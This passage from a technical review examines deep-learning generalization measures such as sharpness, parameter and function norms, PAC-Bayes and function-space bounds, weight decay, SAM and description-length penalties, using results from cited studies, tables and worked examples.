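The Hessian at *cw* is 1/*c*² times the Hessian at *w*, so the second network has a larger norm but about 22,000 times lower raw sharpness. The predictor is unchanged, and adaptive sharpness and the margin are the same in both networks. Dinh and colleagues built their rescaled networks by hand, whereas here training produces them, although in practice people would rarely let a learning rate grow by a factor of 22,000.

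Zhang and Louis used such schedules to train a scale-invariant network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Increasing the learning rate faster raised the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures by many orders of magnitude, while the test error stayed near 10%. Training without weight decay at each growth rate corresponds to training at a constant learning rate with a different strength of weight decay, so the networks did not all compute the same function.

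### A score for instability

To compare more measures, Zhang and Louis trained three architectures on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with seven learning rates, two optimizers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They paired networks that had the same architecture and dataset and test errors within one percentage point of each other. For each measure, they took the median difference in its logarithm over the pairs in each of the six combinations of architecture and dataset, then the median of those six values. The table gives the results as factors.

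| Measure | Typical factor between two networks with similar error |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, noise scaled to each weight | 1.09 |
| Inverse margin | 1.23 |
| Sharpness under random noise, scaled to each weight | 1.27 |
| Sharpness under random noise | 1.5 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 1.7 |
| Parameter norm | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialization | 4.1 |
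| Product of spectral norms | 10²⁸ |

Scaling the noise to each weight makes both the sharpness and the PAC-Bayes measure more stable, as expected from their invariance. The number of weights is perfectly stable but predicts the generalization gap badly, so Zhang and Louis treat stability as necessary but not sufficient.

The scores depend on how one writes a measure. Squaring a measure leaves every ranking of networks the same but squares its factor in the table. The product of spectral norms looks very unstable largely because it multiplies so many layers. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, its typical change is a factor of about 2.9 per layer, close to the path norm's factor for the whole network. A tau-based comparison would not have this problem, because tau uses only the rankings.

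### Harder labels and harder datasets

A useful measure should also rise when the data become harder to learn. The margin-corrected norms of Neyshabur and colleagues rose for random labels, but Zhang and Louis found that whether a measure rises or falls can depend on the learning rate. They used momentum SGD on 10,000 examples. At a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as they corrupted more labels, with values between 10,000 and 100,000. At a rate of 0.1, it rose, with values close to zero.

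They then examined a weight-space PAC-Bayes measure,

√[(‖*w*‖²/4σ² + ln(*n*/δ) + 10)/*n*],

where σ is the noise that the trained weights tolerate. This combines a norm with a form of sharpness. The main text describes such measures as typically insensitive to label noise, but the appendix is less clear-cut. Under Adam at 0.01, the measure rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 with increasing noise. Under Adam at 0.001, it traced a shallow U around 8, and under SGD at 0.01 it stayed between 12 and 13. The choice of optimizer therefore made more difference than the corruption did.

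The weight-space measure also failed to distinguish datasets. For ResNet-50, it gave almost the same value for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 at each sample size, under both Adam and SGD. The test error, however, was lowest on MNIST, higher on FashionMNIST and highest on CIFAR-10, and it fell fastest with more data on MNIST. A function-space bound put the datasets in the right order and reproduced the differences in how fast the error fell. Zhang and Louis calculated this bound on two-class versions of the datasets, so the results are not exactly comparable.

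### The function-space bound

The bound that tracked difficulty comes from Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, so Louis helped to develop the measure that did best in his own comparison. It makes no use of the trained weights. Suppose that someone draws all the weights of a network at random, and let *P* be the probability that the resulting function labels all *n* training examples correctly. Let ε be the true error of a function drawn from the random ones that fit the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over training sets and 1 − γ over such functions,

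−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/*P*) + ln *n* + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)]/(*n* − 1).

A function with true error ε labels all *n* fresh examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so a random function that is bad *and* fits the data is very rare. If *P* is much larger than (1 − ε)ⁿ, most of the functions that fit must be good. With *n* = 10,000, ln(1/*P*) = 1,000 and δ = γ = 0.05, the bound on the error is 9.7%. With random labels and two classes, there are 2ⁿ ways to label the examples, so the average *P* is 2⁻ⁿ, which gives a bound of 50.1%, just above the error of random guessing.

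The quantity ln(1/*P*) is the Bayesian code length from the regression example, because *P* is the probability that the model assigned to the training labels in advance. The function-space bound therefore uses a description length, although the literature classifies it as PAC-Bayes. The weight-space measure is also classified as PAC-Bayes but behaves quite differently when the data change. *P* resembles the volume in the definition of the learning coefficient, but *P* is a share of the whole weight space at a finite sample size, whereas the learning coefficient is an exponent in a limit.

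Nobody can calculate *P* directly for a large network, so Valle-Pérez and Louis approximate it with a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide. They tested the bound in over 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures and five image datasets, and report that it tracks changes in the data, the architecture and the sample size.

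Zhang and Louis added a test on MNIST with shuffled pixels. Applying one fixed shuffle to every image changes the task for ResNet-50, whose architecture depends on which pixels are neighbours, but not for a fully connected network. Shuffling each image independently at random destroys nearly all the useful information.

| Network | Shuffle | Test error | Function-space bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | None | About 3% | 14.2% |
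| Fully connected | Same for all images | About 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | Independent | 49–50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Same for all images | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Independent | 44–46% | 50.4% |

The path norm ranged from 0.016 to 3,375 for ResNet-50, depending on the optimizer and the stopping rule.

The formula for the function-space bound does not include the optimizer or the learning rate, so changing them does not change the bound. The tests with different data are more informative, because the bound could have failed them. The bound cannot explain why one optimizer generalizes better than another. It also misses any benefit from features that a network learns during training, because the Gaussian process has a fixed kernel. Zhang and Louis acknowledge both limits and describe the bound as a tool for calibration. In *Towards a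 better understanding of generalization measures in deep learning*, a doctoral thesis that Louis supervised, Zhang (2025) argues more broadly for measuring complexity in terms of functions instead of weights.

### Bounds that grow with the data, and bounds that stay flat

Nagarajan and Kolter showed in 2019, according to Valle-Pérez and Louis, that several common bounds based on spectral norms increase with the size of the training set, while the measured error falls.

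Zhang and Louis calculated the two parts of Lotfi and colleagues' compressed-weight bounds, the training error of the compressed network and a complexity term, at different sample sizes. The complexity term hardly changed with sample size on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. The training error was large, and it grew with sample size until it was close to the compressed network's test error. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound is tight mainly because this training error is large, and that it describes the quality of the compression more than the success of the original network.

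The bound divides the complexity term by the number of examples, so the limit on the gap still shrinks with more data even if the term stays flat. A flat term is also unsurprising here, because the compression restricts training to a vector of fixed length, 3,500 numbers in one CIFAR-10 experiment and 10,000 in another. The message therefore cannot grow much, and a vector of that length fits a large dataset less well than a small one. The bound remains a valid guarantee for the compressed network. The criticism is stronger against the claim that the bound explains generalization, since the uncompressed network reaches nearly zero training error and the bound does not describe it.

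### Penalizing the norm

Weight decay, one of the oldest interventions on a complexity measure, adds (λ/2)‖*w*‖² to the training loss. It often improves test performance, but this alone does not show that networks generalize because their norms are small.

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The runs used the same weight decay, but some used a large learning rate for the first 250 passes through the data and others used a small one. All runs then continued at a rate of 0.001. Several ended with the same parameter norm and training loss, and therefore the same penalized loss, but had different test errors, so the final norm cannot explain those differences. Only runs that began with a large learning rate reached the best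 test error.

D'Angelo and colleagues propose that weight decay works through the noise in SGD. Without weight decay, the weights keep growing, and the noise fades as the cross-entropy loss approaches zero. Weight decay stops this growth, so with a large learning rate the loss levels off above zero and the noise continues. They conjecture that the noise then acts like a penalty on the squared norm of the Jacobian, the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights.

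This would mean that an intervention on the parameter norm mainly affects two other measures. For a network with one output, the average squared norm of the Jacobian equals the sum of the tangent kernel's eigenvalues. At a zero-loss minimum with squared loss, it also equals half the Hessian trace. But the Jacobian norm does not reliably predict test error either. As the product of learning rate and weight decay rose, the norm fell steadily, while test error was lowest at an intermediate value.

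In another experiment, they trained the same kind of network for a fixed number of steps on between 10,000 and 5 million images from an enlarged version of CIFAR-10. With the largest set, the network saw each image only once and the generalization gap vanished. Weight decay still improved test error slightly, which it could not have done by reducing overfitting. They report a similar pattern for language models, where weight decay lowered the training loss. They conclude that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer". Experiments on image classifiers and language models cannot support so general a claim, but it is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' study, where the parameter norm correlated weakly with the gap when only the weight decay varied.

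### Flat solutions that memorize

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) steers training toward low sharpness, much as weight decay steers it toward a small norm. At each step, it first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. According to theory, SAM favours zero-loss solutions with a small Hessian trace when each step uses one example and the steps are small enough.

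In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) trained small ReLU networks with one hidden layer on 100 examples. The inputs were lists of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label was the product of the first two numbers. Whether the flattest solutions always generalized depended on minor details of the network, such as whether each hidden unit had a bias, a trainable constant added to its input.

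| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM find one that generalizes? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalization | Yes, under a condition on the training set | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

For the network with biases, a hand calculation shows that a useless solution can be as flat as a perfect one. At zero loss, the Hessian trace is twice the squared length of the output's gradient, averaged over the examples. A hidden unit with activation *h* > 0 and output weight *v* adds *h*² to the squared length through its output weight, and *v*² through each of its 30 incoming weights and its bias, for a total of *h*² + 31*v*². That total is at least 2√31·|*vh*|. The products *vh* must add up to the label, which is +1 or −1, so the trace is at least 4√31, or about 22.3.

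Two different networks reach this minimum. The first has a hidden unit for each training example *x*ⱼ, and that unit computes max(*x*ⱼ·*x* − 28, 0) up to a constant factor. The product *x*ⱼ·*x* is 30 for the example itself and at most 28 for any other input, so the unit responds only to its own example. This network fits the training set but outputs zero for every new input. The second has four units, such as max(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, 0), one for each combination of the first two coordinates, and is correct on every input. With suitable constants, both networks have a trace of 22.3.

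The error therefore cannot be a function of this kind of sharpness. Other measures do distinguish the two networks. The parameter norm is about 337 for the memorizing network and 8.2 for the perfect one, and the memorizing network's 100 units take longer to describe than the perfect network's four.

Norm and sharpness are much more closely related in the network without biases. Wen and colleagues prove that the flattest solutions of this network also have a small norm, defined as the sum over hidden units of the length of the incoming weight vector times the absolute value of the outgoing weight. In their experiment, weight decay alone lowered the sharpness and led to perfect generalization, as SAM did. Penalizing either measure thus has a similar effect in this architecture, but the proof connecting them no longer holds when biases are added.

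The oddest result is for layer normalization, where some of the flattest solutions do not generalize, yet SAM found one that does. Something other than flatness must therefore affect which of the equally flat solutions SAM finds, so its success is not good evidence that flatness causes generalization.

### Penalizing description length

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) compared penalties on description length with two penalties on weight size, L1 (the sum of absolute weights) and L2 (the sum of squared weights). They used small recurrent networks that had to predict the next symbol in strings that follow exact rules, such as correctly matched parentheses. For each task, they started with a network that already solved it perfectly and tested whether further optimization would preserve that solution.

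Their code lists the network's units and connections and writes each weight as a fraction. A weight of 1/10 takes few bits to write, while 0.02234 takes more because it equals 1,117/50,000. The penalized score is the total length of a two-part code for the network and the training data, so nobody has to choose a strength for the penalty. This score has no useful gradient, so they used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those that score well. The table gives the length of the selected network in bits and, in brackets, how far its test loss exceeded the theoretical optimum.

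| Task | Starting network | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some *a*'s, then as many *b*'s | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) | 430 (13.0%) |
| Matched parentheses | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) | 353 (15.1%) |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) | 1,757 (12.5%) |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) | 3,004 (7.0%) |
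| A fragment of English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) | 2,625 (39.4%) |

The L2 and description-length penalties select different networks. For matched parentheses, the network chosen under L2 takes ten times as many bits to describe as the one chosen under description length. One reason is that a new unit with small weights adds little to the norm but still takes bits to describe, so a network can have a small norm without having a short description.

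The advantage in test loss is less clear. Most of the networks selected without the description-length penalty gave zero probability to a symbol that did occur, which makes the loss infinite. Abudy and colleagues replaced these zeros with 10⁻¹⁰, so the percentages depend partly on that choice. In two tasks, the description-length penalty replaced a perfect starting network with a much shorter one whose test loss was 2% above the optimum. The starting network for matched parentheses came from an earlier search under the same penalty, so it was already short under this code.

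Most of the difference disappeared when the genetic algorithm could change the weights but not the architecture. On the first task, all the penalties then gave excess losses of 0.1% to 0.2%. For matched parentheses, the excess was 0.1% under description length, 1.1% under L1 and 1.2% under L2. Much of description length's original advantage thus came from preventing the network from growing, which norm penalties do poorly.

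A third experiment started from the perfect weights and trained the network with gradient descent. Training with L1, L2 or no penalty moved the network away from the solution and raised its test loss. This agrees with earlier work. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) found that, for one such language, the correct network is an optimum under description length but not under L1 or L2. The gradient-descent experiment had to leave out the description-length penalty, so it shows a weakness of norm penalties but doesn't show that description length would do better under ordinary training.

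### Good penalties and good measures

Cheng and colleagues distinguish between whether penalizing a quantity helps to train a better network in a particular setting and whether lower values of that quantity go with smaller generalization gaps across many trained networks.

A good penalty can be a poor measure because a comparison across networks includes differences that never arise within a single run. Cheng and colleagues measured each network's parameter norm and its sharpness over a fairly large radius. Among pairs in which one network was lower on both, they counted how often that network had the larger gap in loss. This happened in 3.0% to 6.0% of pairs within each of four collections of CIFAR-10 networks trained with SGD, but in 29.9% when they pooled networks from four architectures. Replacing the parameter norm with the function norm reduced the pooled figure to 2.1%. A penalty may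 also work through a different mechanism from the one its name suggests, as weight decay apparently does when it keeps the noise in SGD from fading.

Cheng and colleagues expect that a measure with strong explanatory power will usually make a promising penalty. But optimization lowers a measure in whatever way is easiest, which may have nothing to do with why the measure was informative. In the two-weight network, a penalty on the Hessian trace can move the weights along the curve of minima to a flatter point without changing any predictions. Some measures are also hard to penalize in practice. The description length that Abudy and colleagues used has no gradient, and the function-space bound depends on the architecture and the data but not on the trained weights, so changing the weights cannot lower it.

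## Comparisons of one measure with another

Two measures' correlations with the generalization gap only limit how closely the measures can agree with each other. Researchers have to calculate both on the same networks to find their actual agreement. The same data can show whether a second measure adds information to the first.

### The learning coefficient and quantization

Urdshals and colleagues compared the estimated learning coefficient with how coarsely one can round a network's weights, a practical stand-in for description length. They used the Pythia language models, which were all trained on the same text in the same order. They studied checkpoints (copies saved during training) from steps 2,000 to 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training runs seemed unstable.

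To quantize a model, the team moved any weight beyond a limit of ±*m* back to that limit, then rounded every weight to the nearest of a fixed number of evenly spaced levels. It searched for the *m* that gave the lowest loss. With 16 levels, each weight takes 4 bits to store. The critical number of levels is the smallest number that raises the loss by no more than 0.5, so a low value means the model is easy to compress.

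Within each model, the critical number of levels rose with the estimated learning coefficient. The relation was close to linear over a large range of checkpoints, with an *R*² (the share of the variation that a linear fit accounts for) of about 0.98 or higher. Urdshals and colleagues regard this as an independent check on their estimates, since nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a large language model.

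The check is weaker than the *R*² suggests, because both quantities rise during training. When the team plotted the critical number of levels against the training step instead, the curves looked much the same. Any other quantity that grows steadily during training would also correlate with both. The estimate failed to rise smoothly only in the three smallest models, which makes them the better test. But the main analysis omits the step-90,000 checkpoint for two of them, because the quantization procedure failed on it. A stricter test would compare models trained for the same number of steps but with different amounts of weight decay, for example.

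The team also left some of the plotted checkpoints out of the linear fits. Restricting a fit to the range where the points lie close to a straight line makes a high *R*² easier to get.

A loss increase of 0.5 is large, because it reduces the probability the model gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) to about 61% of its former value, as a geometric average. The learning coefficient, by contrast, describes what happens as the tolerated increase approaches zero. The team chose 0.5 because the loss begins to climb steeply around there, and it found similar curves at other tolerances.

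According to the team's informal argument, the number of *bits* per weight should grow linearly with the learning coefficient λ, so the number of levels should grow exponentially. A linear fit with an *R*² of 0.98 cannot distinguish exponential from linear growth in the number of levels. For evenly spaced values of λ, a linear fit to an exactly exponential curve has an *R*² of 0.99 if the number of levels doubles over the range and 0.97 if it quadruples.

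A bigger problem is that the predicted effect is too small for any experiment to detect. The formula gives (λ/*d*)·log₂(1/ε) bits per weight for a model with *d* weights, and log₂(1/ε) is 1 at a tolerance ε of 0.5. The estimates of λ are in the hundreds, and the largest model has 6.9 billion weights, so raising λ by 300 in that model should add about 0.00000004 bits per weight. Either the estimates are much too low, which Urdshals and colleagues think is possible, or the relation comes from the curvature-dependent constant that the formula leaves out.

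Curvature alone could make the two quantities rise together. For a quadratic loss, rounding weights to steps of size Δ raises the loss by about Δ²/24 times the Hessian trace, so the critical number of levels is proportional to *m* times the square root of the trace. With the team's sampling settings, the estimate of λ under perfect sampling would be about one twentieth of the trace, as long as most eigenvalues are well below 10. If *m* stayed the same, the number of levels would then grow as the square root of the estimate. A straight line fitted to a square-root curve over a fourfold range also has an *R*² of 0.99. The quadratic approximation may be poor at a loss increase of 0.5, but the experiment does not rule out the possibility that both quantities are measures of sharpness.

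### Factorization, noise and pruning

The team repeated the comparison with other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights.

| Change to the weights | Relation to the estimated learning coefficient |
|---|---|
| Quantization with *m* set to the largest weight | Critical number of levels rises, but the linear fits are worse |
| Factorization | Critical size mostly rises, but levels off late in training for the largest model |
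| Noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerated noise mostly falls, as expected |
| Equal noise on all weights | No simple pattern |
| Pruning | Loss curves too uneven to give a critical value |

Factorization replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones, which saves storage but loses detail. The critical size is the smallest number of weights, as a fraction of the original number, that keeps the loss from rising by more than 0.5. In the small models this fraction is always close to 1, because most of their weights are in the matrices that convert tokens to and from numbers, and the team did not factorize those. For pruning, the team set randomly chosen attention heads (components that combine information from different positions in the text) to zero and retrained the model for 1,000 steps, but did not plot the result against the learning coefficient.

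The noise experiments in effect compare the estimated learning coefficient with sharpness, since a model that tolerates more noise before its loss rises by 0.5 has lower average-case sharpness. When the noise was proportional to each weight, which corresponds to adaptive sharpness, checkpoints with a higher estimated learning coefficient were mostly sharper. The relation was more complicated for equal noise, which corresponds to raw sharpness. Urdshals and colleagues suspect this is because the weights change in size during training. Plots against the training step again looked similar, so the agreement with adaptive sharpness has the same weakness as the result for quantization.

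### A norm beside sharpness

Two measures that often disagree may predict the generalization gap better together than either does alone. Neyshabur and colleagues argued in 2017 that sharpness needs to be combined with a norm. In their comparison of networks trained on true and random labels, the two together explained differences in generalization that sharpness alone could not. Cheng and colleagues describe this evidence as mainly qualitative. A later, large study by Jiang and colleagues seemed to count against the idea, because combining the norm with sharpness gave almost no improvement over sharpness alone.

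Jiang and colleagues had merged sharpness and norm into one number, and Cheng and colleagues suspected that a different formula might have done better. Their own study keeps the two numbers separate, so it doesn't have to choose a formula. It covers 12 combinations of architecture, dataset and optimizer, with 24 to 58 networks in each. The networks in a group differ in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and all have a training loss of at most 0.01. The study measures generalization by the gap between training and test loss.

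The study covers all sixteen pairings of four sharpness measures with four complexity measures. The sharpness measures are the trace and top eigenvalue of the adaptive Hessian, each in an infinitesimal and a finite-scale version. The infinitesimal version is the ordinary curvature at the solution, while the finite-scale version uses large perturbations. For the trace, this means adding noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of half that weight's size, and averaging the rise in loss. The complexity measures are the parameter norm, the function norm, the path norm and the product of spectral norms.

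### The Pareto contradiction rate

The Pareto contradiction rate, the measure from the discussion of penalties, covers pairs of networks in which one is lower on both sharpness and complexity. It is the share of those pairs in which that network has the larger gap. A made-up example with four networks shows how to calculate it.

| Network | Sharpness | Norm | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
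| W | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| X | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |

The four networks form six pairs. On both measures, W is lower than the other three networks, and X and Y are lower than Z, which gives five predictions about which network in a pair has the smaller gap. X and Y have no prediction because X is less sharp but has the larger norm. Four of the five predictions are correct. The prediction for X and Z is wrong because X has the larger gap, so the contradiction rate is 1/5, or 20%.

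The next table gives the rate for some of the real networks. ResNet18 and WideResNet are residual networks, and the versions here have no batch normalization. The pool contains 152 ResNet18 and VGG13 networks, with and without batch normalization, all trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD. VGG13 is a plainer convolutional network.

| Networks | Version of the trace | With parameter norm | With function norm |
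|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Infinitesimal | 49.5% | 4.1% |
| ResNet18 | Finite-scale | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Pool of four architectures | Infinitesimal | 65.6% | 4.1% |
| Pool of four architectures | Finite-scale | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| WideResNet | Infinitesimal | 51.0% | 27.7% |
| WideResNet | Finite-scale | 40.0% | 31.3% |

For ResNet18, the infinitesimal trace was useless when paired with the parameter norm, but the finite-scale trace was very informative. The scale of the perturbation usually mattered much more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue. For VGG13 without batch normalization, the infinitesimal trace and top eigenvalue had contradiction rates of 61.0% and 59.0% with the parameter norm, while their finite-scale versions had rates of 3.0% and 5.6%.

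Even the function norm, which performs well in the pool, fails on WideResNet without batch normalization, where all sixteen pairs had contradiction rates of at least 27.7%. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether this case needs better versions of the two measures or a third factor.

### How often the two measures agree

The contradiction rate ignores every pair of networks on which the two measures disagree. One can calculate how many pairs this leaves out, because Cheng and colleagues also report how often each measure orders a pair wrongly on its own. Suppose these shares are *a* and *b*, and the contradiction rate is *p*. If there are no ties, the two measures agree with each other on a share of pairs equal to

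(1 − *a* − *b*)/(1 − 2*p*).

In the made-up example, sharpness alone misorders two of the six pairs and the norm alone misorders one. The formula gives (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 0.4) = 5/6, which matches the five predictions. The same calculation gives Kendall's tau between the two measures, which is twice the share minus 1.

| Finite-scale trace paired with | Trace alone wrong | Partner alone wrong | Contradiction rate | Measures agree | Tau between them |
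|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm, ResNet18 | 19.1% | 36.4% | 3.4% | 48% | −0.05 |
| Function norm, ResNet18 | 19.1% | 16.2% | 1.5% | 67% | 0.33 |
| Parameter norm, pool of four | 36.1% | 39.4% | 29.9% | 61% | 0.22 |
| Function norm, pool of four | 36.1% | 12.0% | 2.1% | 54% | 0.08 |
| Function norm, WideResNet | 46.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% | 66% | 0.32 |

Sharpness and norm are different measures on these networks. For ResNet18 without batch normalization, the finite-scale trace and the parameter norm are almost unrelated. The method makes a prediction for slightly less than half of the pairs, and the contradiction rate of 3.4% applies only to those.

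The norm still adds information. Replacing it with random numbers would leave the contradiction rate near the trace's own error rate of 19.1%. By the same reasoning, sharpness adds information to the function norm in the pool, where the rate falls from 12.0% to 2.1%. When the two measures disagree in the pool, the function norm is right about three times in four. On WideResNet, adding sharpness to the function norm did not help.

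A linear regression of the gap on both measures uses every network, so it omits no pairs. For VGG13 with batch normalization, the regression has an *R*² of 0.82 with the finite-scale trace alone, 0.30 with the function norm alone, and 0.97 with both. In the pool of four, the function norm alone gives 0.81, and adding the trace raises this only to 0.88. The regressions also show a problem that the contradiction rate does not. For VGG13 without batch normalization, the coefficient of the parameter norm is negative, so at a given sharpness a larger norm goes with a *smaller* gap.

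These results support the argument of Neyshabur and colleagues for several kinds of network. They don't directly overturn the earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues, because the two studies use different networks and different measures of sharpness, and one uses the gap in loss while the other uses the gap in error.

Pooling can also make two measures look better as a pair than they are. When Cheng and colleagues combined six groups of networks from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the finite-scale trace and function norm had a contradiction rate of only 2.7%, even though the pool included the WideResNets for which the same two measures fail. But about 82% of the pairs of networks in the pool compare networks from different groups, so the result mostly reflects differences between groups. The function norm may have a built-in advantage in such comparisons, because it sums 100 logits per image for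 CIFAR-100 and only ten for CIFAR-10, and losses also tend to be higher with more classes.

### Confident mistakes

The function norm measures the size of a network's logits, which directly affects the cross-entropy gap. Suppose a two-class network gets every training example right by 6 logits. On new data, it gets 90% of examples right by the same margin and the other 10% wrong by 3 logits. Its training loss is 0.002 and its test loss is 0.307, so the cross-entropy gap is about 0.30. Doubling all the logits changes no prediction, so the gap in error stays at 10 percentage points. But it doubles the function norm and raises the cross-entropy gap to 0.60, because the loss on each mistake about doubles.

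The function norm may therefore predict the gap in loss partly because it measures how confident a network is in its mistakes. This explanation is an inference from the definitions, and Cheng and colleagues do not discuss it. The restriction to networks with very low training loss makes it more plausible, since the gap then nearly equals the test loss.

Confidence may also explain why the finite-scale versions of sharpness did so much better. In the one-weight classifier from the discussion of sharpness, raising the weight from 2 to 10 lowers the adaptive curvature from 0.42 to 0.0045. Yet adding noise with a standard deviation of half the weight raises the loss by an average of 0.056 when the weight is 2 and 0.062 when it is 10. Large noise sometimes flips the prediction, and a flipped prediction increases the loss more when the logits are larger. A confident network can therefore look very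 flat by infinitesimal sharpness even if its mistakes produce a high loss. The infinitesimal trace ordered more than half of the pairs wrongly in ten of the twelve groups of networks.

Shoham and colleagues address the same problem by correcting the effective dimension with the ratio of a network's mistakes to its uncertainty.

One could test whether confidence explains the function norm's success by repeating the comparison with the gap in error, or by rescaling each network's logits to a common average size before calculating the loss. If the function norm mainly measures confidence, its advantage should shrink in both cases.

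### Four summaries of one matrix

Shoham and colleagues compared the trace and top eigenvalue with two other summaries of curvature, the effective dimension and the log-determinant term from the code length of the regression problem. They trained two perceptrons and a small convolutional network on subsets of 5,000 to 20,000 images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and varied the weight decay, batch size and learning rate. They calculated every measure using the Fisher matrix on the training data to approximate the Hessian.

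The table gives Kendall's tau between each measure and the generalization gap in loss. The block approximation treats each layer separately and simplifies that layer's part of the matrix, while the diagonal approximation ignores all off-diagonal entries.

| Measure | Full matrix | Block approximation | Diagonal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Log-determinant term | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
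| Trace | 0.28 | – | – |
| Top eigenvalue | 0.08 | – | – |

The first two correlations are high enough to show that the effective dimension and the log-determinant term are similar measures. The effective dimension orders 8% of pairs wrongly and the log-determinant term 9%, so they disagree on at most 17% of pairs, and Kendall's tau between them is at least 0.66. This fits the regression problem, where half the effective dimension is the slope of the log-determinant term. The trace orders 36% of pairs wrongly, so it disagrees with the effective dimension on at least 28%. Measures calculated from the same matrix can therefore be nearly interchangeable or quite different, depending on how they combine the eigenvalues.

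The trace and the diagonal approximation of the effective dimension both use only the diagonal entries of the matrix, but the trace has a correlation of 0.28 with the gap and the approximation has a correlation of 0.68. Off-diagonal entries therefore cannot explain the difference. One possible reason is that a single large entry can dominate the trace but can add at most 1 to the effective dimension.

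Some of the advantage of the two better measures could also come from the weight decay, which is the constant *z* in the effective dimension and enters the log-determinant term, but not the trace or top eigenvalue. For a given matrix, more weight decay lowers both of the better measures, and it may also reduce the generalization gap. Dividing the trace by the weight decay would make the comparison fairer, since the effective dimension is close to this ratio when all the eigenvalues are small compared with the weight decay.

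The correlations also depend on how badly the networks overfit. Shoham and colleagues sorted the networks by the ratio of mistakes to uncertainty and recalculated tau in a moving window that covered half of them. The effective dimension predicted the gap better among well-calibrated networks than among heavily overfitted ones, and overfitting weakened its predictions more than those of the other measures.

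## Arguments for one quantity and for several

Many theorists argue on general grounds about whether the measures reflect one underlying quantity. These arguments often conflate three claims. The first is that two measures are equal, meaning that they rank all networks in the same order. The second is that they have a common cause. For example, an infection raises both body temperature and the white-cell count, so the two often rise together although neither is a function of the other. The third is that they play the same role in an explanation, as a fuse and a circuit breaker both protect a circuit from overload. Equality is the strongest claim, and evidence for a common cause or a common role does not establish it.

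### Compressibility

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes the most general case for a single idea, which he calls a soft inductive bias. A soft bias allows every function but favors some over others, whereas a hard bias excludes some functions altogether, as when a statistician fits only straight lines. Wilson's example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on the squared coefficient of *x*^*j* that grows as γ^*j* for some γ above 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on *x* and 1,024 if it is on *x*¹⁰. If the data lie on a line, the fitted polynomial is that line, and higher powers enter only when they are needed to fit the data. In Wilson's simulations, a 15th-degree polynomial with such a penalty did at least as well at every sample size as a quadratic or an unpenalized 15th-degree polynomial.

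Wilson makes "simple" precise with the bound for compressed weights. The bound holds for any prior *P* over functions, if the prior is fixed in advance, with ln(1/*P*) in place of the codeword length. He chooses a prior that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program for the function, and uses the size of the stored network as an upper limit on that program's length. Zhang and colleagues had written that nobody knew a formal measure by which large networks are simple, and Wilson replies that the length of the shortest program is one. He cites a bound by Lotfi and colleagues that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

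Wilson also connects compressibility with flatness and with the Hessian effective dimension, which counts the sharp directions. Flatter solutions are more compressible. As a network gets wider, they fill a larger share of the weight space, which makes them easier to find. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the loss was low enough, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones.

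This argument supports the view that the measures play a common role, because anything that allows a shorter code for a network also lowers the upper bound on its generalization gap. It doesn't support the view that they are the same quantity, and Wilson himself says that Hessian flatness depends on the parametrization and is not the only influence on generalization. He also relates effective dimension to the effective ranks of Bartlett and colleagues, and writes that larger linear models favour solutions of low effective rank. But the theorem on benign overfitting requires a high effective rank among the small eigenvalues, so a low value is desirable for effective dimension but not for this effective rank.

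A more basic objection is that a short description guarantees a small gap, but a long one does not imply a large gap. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training example, so its description must include the stored examples. If each example takes three bits, the bound on the gap is 102 percentage points, however many examples there are. Yet such a classifier mislabels only a few percent of handwritten digits. A code chosen before seeing the data therefore cannot account for every case of good generalization.

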